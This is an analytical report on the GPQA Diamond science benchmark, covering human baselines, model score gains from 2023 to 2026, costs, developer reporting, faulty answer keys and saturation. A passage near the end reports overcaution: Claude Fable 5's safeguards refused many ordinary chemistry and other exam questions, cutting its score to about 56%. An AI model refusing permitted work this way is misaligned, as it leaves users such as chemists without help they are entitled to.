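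Only a few people answered each GPQA question, but there were hundreds of questions, so the overall averages are much more reliable than the result for any one question. A larger panel would mainly help decide which questions to keep, and it would have been expensive at GPQA's rates.

Lack of time or motivation is a more serious concern for the experts than for the non-experts. The non-experts' bonuses and long attempts suggest that few of them were guessing just to finish, but Rein's rough breakdown allowed only 15 minutes for each expert check. The experts might have avoided some careless mistakes with more time, so 65% is best read as their accuracy when working fairly quickly.

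Some newer benchmarks let people prepare. For *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems plan and interpret experiments, researchers recruited 24 people with directly relevant experience and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two people attempted each task, and the better attempt became the baseline. Scoring GPQA this way would raise its expert baseline even if nobody prepared. If each expert is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one of two is right 91% of the time. Both figures are valid, but the higher one measures the best result from a pair rather than the accuracy of a typical expert.

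Nobody seems to have given GPQA's non-experts this kind of preparation. A physicist who studied organic chemistry for two days before attempting ten questions would probably score above 34%. The questions are therefore Google-proof only for someone who has almost no preparation and about half an hour.

The non-experts also worked in 2023 and without AI help. By September 2026, Vals AI had recorded four models above 94% on the Diamond set, so an outsider could now outscore the experts by copying a chatbot's answers. "Google-proof" therefore refers only to ordinary web search, and the non-experts' failure in 2023 doesn't predict how a non-expert with today's tools would do. This doesn't undermine GPQA's original purpose, because if the non-experts had asked a model, the test would have measured the model.

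AI help can also distort a human baseline, because people's answers may then reflect how far they trust the model as well as what they know. In another part of their project, Recchia and colleagues had clinicians answer 319 medical exam questions, chosen so that a version of GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong. The clinicians could search the web and see GPT-4's answer. After the first 149 questions, the researchers warned them that the model did badly on this set. One clinician's agreement with the answer key then rose from 46% to 58% on the remaining 170 questions, while agreement with the model fell from 69% to 58%. The other clinicians showed no significant change, so the warning may not have been the cause.

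Studies now differ in how they handle AI help. *Soohak* (2026), a set of research-level mathematics problems, allowed participants to use web search and mathematical software, but banned language models and asked participants to avoid search features that use AI. Participants received $340 and had a nominal limit of four and a half hours for the 79 problems in the human test. Anyone who attempted them all had less than three and a half minutes for each on average. The paper reports that conditions varied between sessions.

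By contrast, participants in *AppSci-Bench* (2026) could use the Claude Code assistant to complete its tasks, which involve building AI agents. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours, and on most tasks the better of the two beat the AI system working alone. This kind of baseline measures what a person can do with an AI model, which helps in deciding whether to keep the person involved but is much less useful for finding out whether a question is hard for people. *TasteVal* falls between the two approaches. An AI model wrote the code for the human experts, but they had to design and interpret the experiments without its help.

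Researchers also disagree about whom to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI. Most of them would probably score close to chance on GPQA. Their scores would be a poor baseline for expert science, but they would show how unusual the people who score 70% are.

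Romero and colleagues want to describe a task's difficulty by the share of the world's population that could do it. On a base-10 scale, a task that one person in 1,000 can do is at level 3, and one that one person in 10,000 can do is at level 4. This avoids deciding who counts as an expert. However, nobody has tested the whole world, so they ask a language model to extrapolate from the groups that have taken a test. Four-option questions would also need a correction for guessing, because someone guessing at random would be right about a quarter of the time.

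Whichever group researchers choose, they can at least report what they did. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. For a human baseline, a company has to disclose at least the number of participants, their qualifications and scores, and the time and resources they were allowed. For full credit, it also has to describe recruitment, uncertainty, incentives, the time people actually spent, and any important differences from the AI's test.

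OpenAI's 2024 announcement would fall well short of this standard, although it came earlier and wasn't about dangerous capabilities. It describes the experts' qualifications only as PhDs and leaves out nearly everything else. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard and still found noticeable gaps.

McCaslin and colleagues also allow companies to leave out a human baseline when models already score far above experts, because the comparison no longer helps interpret the results. The best models have reached that point on the Diamond set. A better test of PhD holders would now be most useful for measuring how hard the questions are for people and learning whether the 30% they missed came from gaps in knowledge, haste or a poor match with their specialties.

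## How fast models closed the gap

GPT-4 answered 39% of the Diamond questions correctly when GPQA came out in November 2023. Less than three years later, GPT-6 Astra answered 96.0% correctly, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The table shows the scores in between. Epoch AI and Vals AI ran the test themselves, while the OpenAI column gives the company's published figures.

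| Date | Model | OpenAI | Epoch AI | Vals AI | Level passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% | 33% | | Non-experts (34%) |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | | 43% | | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 50.6% | 49% | 50.3% | |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 73.3% | 70% | | |
| September 2024 | o1 | 77.3% | | 73.2% | Experts (about 70%) |
| April 2025 | o3 | | | 84.1% | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 85.6% | |
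| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | | | 91.7% | 90% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 92% | | 91.7% | |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | | | 95.5% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | | | |

Models scored about the same as the non-experts from the start. Epoch AI recorded 33% for GPT-4, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance can shift a score) of about three points, so the result isn't clearly different from 39% or from the non-experts' 34%. GPT-4 Turbo, released in the same month as GPQA, clearly outscored the non-experts.

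Models took ten months to pass the experts. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, and released an early version called o1-preview. o1 was the first model to outscore the company's PhD experts, who got about 70%. Independent tests made the lead look smaller. Epoch AI measured o1-preview at exactly 70%, and Vals AI later measured o1 at 73%. By the spring of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had scored 81% and 84%, which was stronger evidence that models had passed the experts.

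Gemini 3 Pro passed 90% in November 2025, 14 months after o1's announcement, and GPT-5.2 matched its score a month later. In late October 2026, GPT-6 Astra still had the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, at 96.3%, although Google had released Gemini 4 Argon the month before. Vals AI had already stopped testing new models when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A model that scores 96% misses only about eight questions, so later models can't score much higher.

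### Points gained per year

OpenAI's published figures cover the whole period, so they are the easiest to turn into a rate of progress.

| Period | Score | Points per year | Questions missed out of 198 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to May 2024 | 39% to 50.6% | 23 | 121 to 98 |
| May to September 2024 | 50.6% to 77.3% | 80 | 98 to 45 |
| September 2024 to December 2025 | 77.3% to 92% | 12 | 45 to 16 |
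| December 2025 to September 2026 | 92% to 96.0% | 5 | 16 to 8 |

The rate of 23 points per year before GPT-4o is too high because it is counted from November 2023, when GPT-4 was tested, and the model was older than that. The version Epoch AI tested dates from June 2023. Counting from then, the gain was about 13 points per year.

The rate of 80 points per year between GPT-4o and o1 is also somewhat too high, because it compares only OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 56% in Epoch AI's test by June 2024. Three months later, o1-preview scored 70%, a gain of 14 points, or 56 points per year, which is still much faster than in any other period.

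Progress seems to slow sharply after that, partly because a model that already gets 92% right can gain at most eight more points. Near the top of the scale, the number of mistakes is a better guide. It fell by almost two thirds between September 2024 and December 2025, or by half every ten months, and then halved again in the next nine months. By that measure, models improved at about the same pace throughout. How much the last few questions matter depends on how many of them are faulty.

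### Physics first, then chemistry

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included scores for each subject.

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| Biology | 19 | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |

The scores in the announcement imply that there were 86 questions in physics, 93 in chemistry and 19 in biology, although it doesn't give these numbers. OpenAI also had each model answer every question 64 times and scored the most common answer, a method called majority voting. GPT-4o's majority-vote scores were 68.6% in physics, 43.0% in chemistry and 63.2% in biology. These match 59 out of 86, 40 out of 93 and 12 out of 19, and the three totals add up to 198. The other two models' scores fit the same totals.

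o1 answered about 53 more questions correctly than GPT-4o. About 29 of those were in physics, 23 in chemistry and only one in biology. The biology set is so small that a single question is worth more than five points, so it says little about whether o1 was better at biology at all.

Physics scores probably rose the most because many of the questions end in a calculation. The improvement was similar on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, where o1 scored 94.8% and GPT-4o scored 60.3%. A chemistry question is more likely to depend on how a particular compound behaves, and careful working doesn't help much if the model lacks that information.

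Chemistry accounted for about 33 of the 45 questions that o1 missed, so later models had to improve at chemistry to reach their current scores. GPT-6 Astra misses about eight questions in total. Even if all eight were chemistry questions, it would score 91% in that subject, 27 percentage points higher than o1.

### What drove the scores up

One cause was larger training runs. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Epoch AI estimated the compute behind dozens of models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and compared it with their scores. Below 10²⁴ operations, most models scored near chance. A few did much worse than chance because they didn't give their answers in the required format, and one of them, Yi-1.5-34B, scored 6%. Above 10²⁴ operations, scores rose by about 12 points with every tenfold increase in compute:

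Expected gain in points ≈ 12 × log₁₀(ratio of compute)

For example, the larger of two of the Llama 3.1 models that Meta released on the same day in July 2024 took 4.8 times as much compute as the smaller one, so the formula predicts that it would score about 8 points higher. It scored 6 points higher, at 51% compared with 45%.

The 12 points may overstate the effect of compute alone, because the largest models also tend to be newer and use better training methods. Those methods made a large difference. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, from June 2024, scored 43% with about 1.3 × 10²⁴ training operations. GPT-4 had scored 33% a year earlier with about 2.1 × 10²⁵, or 16 times as many. GPT-4's compute is a rough estimate, but even the low end of Epoch AI's range is six times DeepSeek-Coder-V2's compute.

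Compute also can't explain the whole climb. By the formula, going from 39% to 96% would take about 56,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, far more than any company could have added in under three years. The step from GPT-4o to o1 alone would have taken about 170 times as much, but it happened within four months. Epoch AI's trend leaves out o1 because there was no estimate of its compute.

OpenAI attributes o1's improvement to reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts many problems and developers reward it for good results. The rewards make the model more likely to repeat the reasoning that led to them. Through this training, o1 learned to write out a long chain of thought, notice and correct mistakes, and try another approach when the first one failed.

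Charts in the announcement show that o1's accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI increased either the amount of reinforcement learning or the time the model spent reasoning. But those charts are for AIME, a mathematics exam for high school students. OpenAI didn't publish equivalent charts for GPQA, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each factor contributed to the GPQA score.

Some evidence suggests that extra computation at answer time isn't enough without the training. With majority voting, GPT-4o did 64 times as much work on each question, and its score rose from 50.6% to 56.1%. In Vals AI's tests, o1 used only about three times as many tokens as GPT-4o and scored 23 points higher. (Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write, usually a short word or part of a longer one.) Majority voting helps when a model's mistakes are random, but if the model makes the same mistake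 most times, the majority answer will be wrong. A model that checks its own working may catch the mistake.

Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee a good score either. Mistral Medium 3.5 used 13,590 tokens per question and scored 35%, while GPT-5.6 Sol used 4,840, slightly fewer than o1, and scored 95%. A given model usually scores higher when it reasons for longer, but the gains since 2024 can't have come only from longer reasoning. Newer models contain more knowledge, or reason better with the same number of tokens, or both.

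A smaller model can partly make up for its size by generating more text as it works, though. Qwen 3.8 27B scored 89% with 27 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Llama 3.3, an older model with 70 billion parameters, scored 50%. Qwen used nine times as many tokens as Llama.

### The falling cost of a given score

Vals AI's figures also show how much cheaper each level of performance has become. Developers charge by the token, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for those it reads. Vals AI doesn't count the two separately, so the costs below use the higher price for every token and are slight overestimates.

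| Model | Date | Score | Tokens per question | Price per million tokens | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | September 2024 | 73.2% | 5,010 | $60 | 30 cents |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without extended reasoning | Late 2025 | 76.3% | 2,490 | $1.68 | 0.4 cents |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.6% | 8,200 | $10 | 8 cents |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 85.4% | 6,770 | $0.50 | 0.3 cents |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 91.7% | 23,570 | $14 | 33 cents |
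| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2026 | 91.7% | 9,850 | $1.20 | 1.2 cents |

Within about a year of o1's announcement, DeepSeek V3.2 scored slightly higher than o1 at about one seventieth of the cost. Running all 198 questions would have cost about $60 with o1 and 83 cents with DeepSeek V3.2. The cost of scoring 91.7% fell by a factor of 28 in less than nine months.

Not all of this fall in price is technical progress. Grok 4 Fast came out only a month after GPT-5, got nearly the same score and cost about 24 times less, so the difference between two companies' prices can be as large as a year of improvement. Gemini 3 Pro reached 91.7% a month before GPT-5.2, at about 10 cents per question. The first model to reach a score is often expensive, and measuring the fall from its price makes the trend look steeper.

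By Rein's rough figures, one expert check of a GPQA question took 15 minutes and cost $25. GPT-5.6 Luna takes less than a minute per question, at about 1/2,000 of the cost, though the experts also had to comment on the question.

### Whether developers inflate their scores

Most people first see a GPQA score in a launch announcement, written by a company with an interest in reporting a high number. The company could raise the score without lying by having the model answer each question 64 times and counting only the most common answer. This would have added more than five points to GPT-4o's score, and a reader who missed the small print would not know the method had been used.

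To check for this, Epoch AI compared its own scores with the published ones for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. For each model, it divided the gap between the two scores by the standard error of its own score. GPT-5's gap was 1.2 points and its standard error was 2.2, a ratio of 0.55. If both scores measured the same thing, chance would produce a gap at least that large 59% of the time. By convention, a gap is statistically significant only if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time, which here requires a gap of about twice the standard error.

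| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 5.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 5.5 |
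| Mistral Large 2 | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 5.3 |

None of the gaps was significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. But the test was lenient enough that a developer could have added another two points to any of these scores without being caught. Epoch AI's margin of error for the comparison was also probably too wide, because both sides used the same 198 questions and neither could have been lucky with an easier set.

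Of the seven scores that developers published, six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average gap was 1.1 points. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that the company had endorsed. The pattern could still be chance, since seven coin tosses come up at least this lopsided about one time in eight. It could also come from harmless choices, such as a better prompt or a higher setting for how long the model works. The gap is small compared with the 57 points that models have gained since GPT-4.

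More recent scores agree more closely. OpenAI reported 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra, slightly below Artificial Analysis's 96.3%, and 94.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, slightly below Vals AI's 95.2%. For three competing models, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenAI reported slightly higher scores than Vals AI did. Among OpenAI's own models in the timeline, excluding GPT-4, the scores for o1 differ most, by four points. OpenAI had tested o1 with the maximum amount of working, which may explain the difference.

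Testing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 raised a different problem. Anthropic's safeguards against potentially harmful requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity also blocked many ordinary exam questions. Vals AI reports in *Claude Fable 5* that it passed any refused question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) did the same in its own tests and found that it had to do so mostly on science questions.

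With this help, Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that the score falls to 55.56% if refusals count as wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.8 must therefore have supplied about 74 of the correct answers. Only 19 of the questions are about biology, so the safeguards must also have blocked many in other subjects, presumably chemistry.

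The 93% score came from two models working together, and the 56% score includes refusals as wrong answers, so neither is a good measure of what Claude Fable 5 knows. It was probably right on more than 90% of the questions it answered. But for a chemist deciding which model to use, the refusals matter more than any difference between the top scores.

### Why evaluators retired the test

Vals AI has archived its GPQA page and no longer runs the test on new models, because scores have saturated. On its final list, dated 1 September 2026, 26 of the 138 entries score above 90%, and the top ten are within 2.3 points of one another, a difference of four or five questions.

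Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA from its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score, at about the same time. The index still included GPQA when the company evaluated Claude Fable 5 in June. By the end of September, GPQA was not among the ten tests listed in the company's *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which explains the company's methods, now lists GPQA Diamond under "Legacy Evaluations", along with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

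The index has since moved further from GPQA's format. Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) released on 27 October, has nine tests, none of them multiple choice. For the first time, most of the index comes from tests whose questions or answers are private, unlike GPQA, which anyone can download. The science portion now consists of research-level physics problems and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks that a model carries out on a computer.

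Developers have been slower to stop using GPQA Diamond. OpenAI described earlier science benchmarks as saturated in December 2025, yet it still included GPQA Diamond in its launch table for GPT-6 Astra nine months later. The same table shows why evaluators wanted a different test. The five models with scores on both benchmarks range from 92.6% to 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and from 21.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science.

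## Faulty questions, statistical noise and the top of the scale

A model that scores 96% on the Diamond set disagrees with the answer key on about eight of its 198 questions. If the key is wrong on some of those eight, the model may have given the better answer. If another model disagrees with the key on only six or seven, its lead may be luck. Errors in the key and luck matter much more at this level than they did when the best model scored 39%.

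### The accuracy ceiling

After people on Twitter found a mistake in one of GPQA's physics questions and began to doubt the rest, Rein responded in a post on a New York University website. He wrote that many more questions probably contained mistakes, perhaps up to a third of those collected, but that the benchmark was still useful.

Rein starts from an estimate that 74% of the questions in the extended set are sound, based on how often the expert validators agreed with the key. He assumes that models learn to answer sound questions before they learn to match faulty keys. If so, a model that improves from 40% to 70% is getting better at science. A model that scores well above 74% must also be matching the key on questions where the experts didn't, and many of those contain mistakes.

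One model can still outscore another above this accuracy ceiling, but the difference increasingly reflects skill at predicting question writers' mistakes. Rein considers that skill useful, though it isn't what people want a science test to measure. On this view, faulty questions lower the highest meaningful score, but scores below the ceiling remain valid.

In practice the ceiling is less exact. If none of the four options is right, a model has to guess, and it will match the key about a quarter of the time. A model that knew all the science but couldn't predict the writers' mistakes could score up to 74% + 26%/4, or 80.5%. The order of learning is also only roughly right, since a model may match the key on an easy question with a harmless mistake long before it can solve the hardest sound questions.

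Rein estimated that between 74% and 100% of the Diamond questions were sound. The filter implies 100% only if experts who matched the answer key did so for the right reasons, and Rein had no measurement of how often they didn't. He guessed that this was rare, so he thought Diamond scores above 74% still reflected scientific ability. The only check he could think of was to have the writers and validators discuss every question together.

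### Faulty questions that experts can still answer

The physics question that started the argument shows how a mistake can leave the answer within reach. Physicists describe a quantum state with a matrix, ρ, and they describe a process that changes the state, such as noise, as a channel, E. They can write a channel using a set of matrices called Kraus operators:

E(ρ) = A₀ρA₀† + A₁ρA₁† + …

Here † means swapping a matrix's rows and columns and taking complex conjugates. The operators must also satisfy a completeness condition, A₀†A₀ + A₁†A₁ + … = I, where I is the identity matrix. This keeps the total probability at 1.

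The question asked for the right way to write a state after it passes through the depolarizing channel, which models noise that randomises the state. It referred to the Kraus operators of a state, but only channels have Kraus operators. This is the misapplied term that the second expert validator noticed too late for a revision.

Rein also says that the first operator's coefficient, √(1 − 3*p*/4), where *p* is the strength of the noise, should be √(3/4 − 3*p*/4). His correction seems wrong. In the standard form of this channel, *p* = 0 means no noise, so the state should not change and the coefficient should be 1. The question's formula gives 1, while Rein's gives 0.87.

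Despite both problems, the options contained enough information for experts to find the keyed answer. The first validator pointed out that a solver could find it by elimination. A physicist who contacted Rein after the release recognised it from the completeness condition and the requirement that a channel be linear in ρ, so that doubling ρ, for example, doubles the result.

The iron titration in GPQA's published example prompt has a worse fault, because its answer key is wrong. The two equivalence points should be at 10 and 20 millilitres, not 25 and 35. The question also specifies too little acid. Dissolving one millimole of iron takes two millimoles of hydrobromic acid, but 10 millilitres at the stated concentration contain only one. With these amounts, half of the iron would never dissolve, and no acid would be left for the permanganate reactions, which also need it.

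A chemist who overlooks the acid will probably still recognise the option marked correct, because its two points are 10 millilitres apart and the only option with the right volume for the iron leaves out the bromide. To do so, they have to guess that the question's writer got the first volume wrong and the second step right. Rein expects skill at this kind of guessing to matter above the ceiling.

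This example comes from a prompt, so it isn't evidence of how many Diamond questions have wrong answer keys. Evaluators who use the prompt put a faulty calculation before every question, though one bad example out of five is unlikely to change many answers.

### What a score of 96% implies

When Rein gave his range, no model had come close to the top of it. Scores near 96% now make it possible to narrow the range. If a model answers every sound question correctly and scores 96% overall, it must also match some of the faulty answer keys, and how many it matches depends on how many are faulty.

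| Share of questions that are sound | Faulty questions out of 198 | Share of faulty keys the model must match |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | 51 | 85% |
| 80% | 40 | 80% |
| 90% | 20 | 60% |
| 95% | 10 | 20% |
| 96% | 8 | 0% |

At the bottom of Rein's range, 51 questions would have faulty answer keys, and the model would have to match 85% of those keys, compared with about 25% by guessing. It would have to match even more if it got any sound questions wrong.

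Such a high score has three possible explanations, which can all be partly true. The simplest is that few Diamond questions are faulty. Another is that many are faulty in predictable ways, as in the Kraus question. Models may also have memorised the keys, which have been on the web since 2023. A model could score 96% even if dozens of questions were clumsily worded, because a competent solver still finds the keyed answer to those. But unless models have memorised the keys, the score makes it unlikely that many keys are answers that no amount of science would lead to.

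### Independent audits of the Diamond set

The most direct way to count faulty questions is to ask new experts. The review by Recchia and colleagues marked seven of the 198 questions as unreliable. The researchers also accepted improvements to the wording of seven questions and changed the answer options of 19. Most of those 19 changes had nothing to do with errors. The reviewers had to write a deceptive argument for a wrong answer, and for some questions they couldn't write a good one without changing an option, which suggests that the wrong options were weak.

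The reviewers kept 191 questions and revised or rewrote the worked solutions to 45 of them. GPT-4 had drafted the solutions from the writers' explanations, so it may have introduced many of the errors. In three cases, the reviewer confirmed that the draft had added no new mistakes but wouldn't vouch for the original solution.

A second approach looks for questions that better models are less likely to get "right". *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* applies it to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, gives each model an ability θ and describes each question with a curve:

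P(match the key) = *c* + (*d* − *c*)/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

The curve depends on the question's difficulty *b* and on *a*, which controls how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The weakest models match the key with probability *c*, mostly by guessing, and the strongest with probability *d*. For a sound question, *d* should be close to 1, but if the key is wrong, strong models will avoid the keyed option and *d* will be close to 0.

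The researchers fitted a curve to each question twice, with *d* fixed first at 1 and then at 0, and flagged the question if the second curve fitted better. Across all seven benchmarks, 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels were judged wrong, mostly by another AI model.

This method flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions in the analysis, or 3.6%. That rate is close to the average for all the benchmarks, but much higher than the rate of below 1% for the multiple-choice versions of two mathematics sets. Only one of the six Diamond questions was among the 200 most suspicious questions.

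The researchers think the six questions are probably false alarms. On a hard question with a good distractor, weak models guess at random while stronger ones learn just enough to choose the distractor, which produces the same falling curve as a wrong key. But the researchers had no experts to check GPQA's keys, so they assumed from the start that the keys were correct. Their view of the six questions therefore isn't an independent finding.

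The two most suspicious questions both ask for a judgement about good research practice. One asks what to do before simulating how a drug molecule binds to its target, and the other asks which data problems in genomics most often cause errors that are hard to spot. Experts could reasonably disagree about either. Another of the six asks for a ratio between the amounts of silicon in two stars. The answer key's value is about three times the one that most dissenting models chose, and an astronomer could settle which is right by redoing the calculation.

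The 33 missing questions could also matter. The paper mentions no exception for an expert's demonstrable mistake, so it may have left out the questions that qualified under that exception, which are the most likely to be faulty.

A third check comes from *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), a study of what happens when models have to answer before they finish reasoning. It flagged four Diamond questions on which models disagreed with the key. On two of them, all seven models that did the reasoning chose the same answer instead of the key's. Those models averaged 88% on the Diamond set. If their mistakes were independent, the expected number of questions missed by all seven would be below 0.0001. Their agreement must therefore have a common cause. The models may share a gap in knowledge or have misread the questions in the same way, or their answers may be right and the key wrong.

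The researchers checked three of the four questions by hand. For one, they found independent support for the view that the answer key was wrong. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice, which makes guessing a little easier but doesn't affect anyone who knows the answer.

| Audit | Method | Questions flagged | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | 20 experts reviewed worked solutions | 7 of 198 (3.5%) | Reviewers saw the keyed answer first |
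| *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* | Patterns in 114 models' answers | 6 of 165 (3.6%) | A tempting distractor looks like a wrong key |
| *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* | Seven models' disagreement with the key | 4 of 198 (2.0%) | Models can share a mistake |

The audits may have flagged different questions, which makes their similar percentages less reassuring. If there was no overlap, they flagged 17 in total, or 8.6% of the set. Some of those are surely false alarms, and all three methods can miss a wrong answer key that experts or models find convincing. But none of them found anything close to 51 faulty questions. If seven questions are faulty, the number that the experts disputed, the accuracy ceiling is 191 out of 198, or 96.5%, just above the best scores so far.

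A model that had memorised the answer key should reproduce its errors, but all seven models rejected the keyed answer to the question whose key is probably wrong. They either hadn't memorised that answer or gave more weight to their own working. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses the same idea to look for models that have seen the answers. It found that one model agreed with 78% of the probably wrong labels on benchmarks of human preferences, compared with 38% for similar models, but didn't stand out on factual multiple-choice questions.

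A fixed number of wrong keys matters more as models improve. GPT-4 missed 121 Diamond questions, so seven wrong keys could explain at most 6% of its misses. For GPT-5.2, which missed 16, they could explain up to 44%, and for GPT-6 Astra, which missed eight, up to 88%. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited six later, harder physics sets and traced most of the supposedly wrong answers they examined to faulty questions, keys or grading.

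A few wrong answer keys have little effect on comparisons between models whose scores are far apart. When *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* recalculated its main comparison on GPQA without the four flagged questions, the gap went from 9.2 points to 9.4. The gaps between today's best models are much smaller.

### How much of a score is luck

Even with a perfect answer key, a test of 198 questions gives an imprecise score. Another 198 questions of the same kind would suit some models better and others worse. For a score *s* on *n* questions, the standard error from this kind of luck is:

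Standard error = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

About 95% of the time, a model's score on the sample falls within two standard errors of the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions.

| Score on 198 questions | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 3.5 points | ±6.8 |
| 70% | 3.3 points | ±6.4 |
| 94% | 1.7 points | ±3.3 |
| 96% | 1.4 points | ±2.7 |

The margin of error shrinks near the top of the scale, but the gaps between models have shrunk faster. In 2024, o1 scored almost 27 points higher than GPT-4o, nearly six times the standard error of that gap. On Vals AI's final list, the top five models scored between 93.94% and 95.45%. The 1.5-point gap between the first and fifth models is only two thirds of its standard error.

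The five models got 189, 188.5, 187.5, 187 and 186 of the 198 questions right. The halves suggest that each score averages two runs, perhaps one for each of the two prompts that Vals AI describes. Averaging more runs reduces the variation that comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, but it doesn't reduce the chance that these particular questions happen to suit one model.

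The calculation above treats the two models as if they had taken different tests. Since they answered the same questions, a fairer comparison uses only the questions that one got right and the other didn't. If the models are equally good, each has a 50% chance of being the one that got such a question right.

If the leader got three of these questions right and the other model got none, the lead could easily be luck, because three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. Five tosses all land the same way 6% of the time, and six do so 3%. By the usual 5% standard, a lead of fewer than six questions, or about three points, can't be significant on a single run. If each model also got some questions right that the other missed, which is more realistic, the lead has to be larger still.

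A model would therefore need to get at least 196 questions right, or 99%, to be significantly better than one that got 190. But if seven answer keys are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer can score at most 191. To get 196, a model would have to match five of the wrong keys. On those assumptions, the Diamond set can no longer show that a new model is significantly better at science than the best current ones.

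A larger test would help. If two models scored 94% and 96% on separate tests, the gap would become statistically significant with about 900 questions each, more than four times as many as the Diamond set has.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this kind of comparison into a measure of how saturated a benchmark is. They take the scores of the first and fifth models, *s*₁ and *s*₅, and divide the gap between them by its standard error:

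R = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/√((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅))/*n*)

Saturation index = exp(−R²)

If the five models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. The index is 0.37 if the gap equals its standard error and 0.02 if the gap is twice its standard error. The researchers call an index of 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 high, and 0.9 or more very high.

Unusually, they use the square root of the number of questions in place of *n*. Benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and the largest have such small standard errors that they would otherwise hardly ever count as saturated. They therefore treat the Diamond set as if it had 14 questions.

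| Top five scores | Index with the reduced sample size | Index with all 198 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 87.7% to 82.9% (the study's data, from 2025) | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| 95.45% to 93.94% (Vals AI, September 2026) | 0.97 | 0.64 |

The index rises over time with either sample size, but the label depends heavily on which size is used. On the September 2026 scores, saturation is very high with the reduced sample size and moderate with the real one. When Akhtar and colleagues tested this across their benchmarks, using the full number of questions left the ranking much the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same label.

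The label "moderate" is also misleadingly mild. A gap that is significant at the usual 5% level gives an index of about 0.02, so an index of 0.64 already means that the first and fifth models cannot be told apart with any confidence.

The study's table lists 564 questions for the Diamond set, which has 198. Using 564 lowers the index for the 2025 scores from 0.88 to 0.80, but both values are high. The table also gives "None" under known issues with the data, although Rein had written that some Diamond questions probably contained mistakes.

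Another limitation is that the index doesn't measure how close models are to the accuracy ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, where the top models have similar scores well below the ceiling. But they take the highest score so far as the ceiling, so their formula can't separate the two. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, has an index of 0.99, though its top scores are only about 79%. For the Diamond set, the evidence that models have no room left to improve comes from the audits, not the index.

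### What makes a benchmark last

Of the 60 text-based benchmarks in the study, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a small difference that was not statistically significant. However, when the researchers analysed all the benchmarks' properties together, age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

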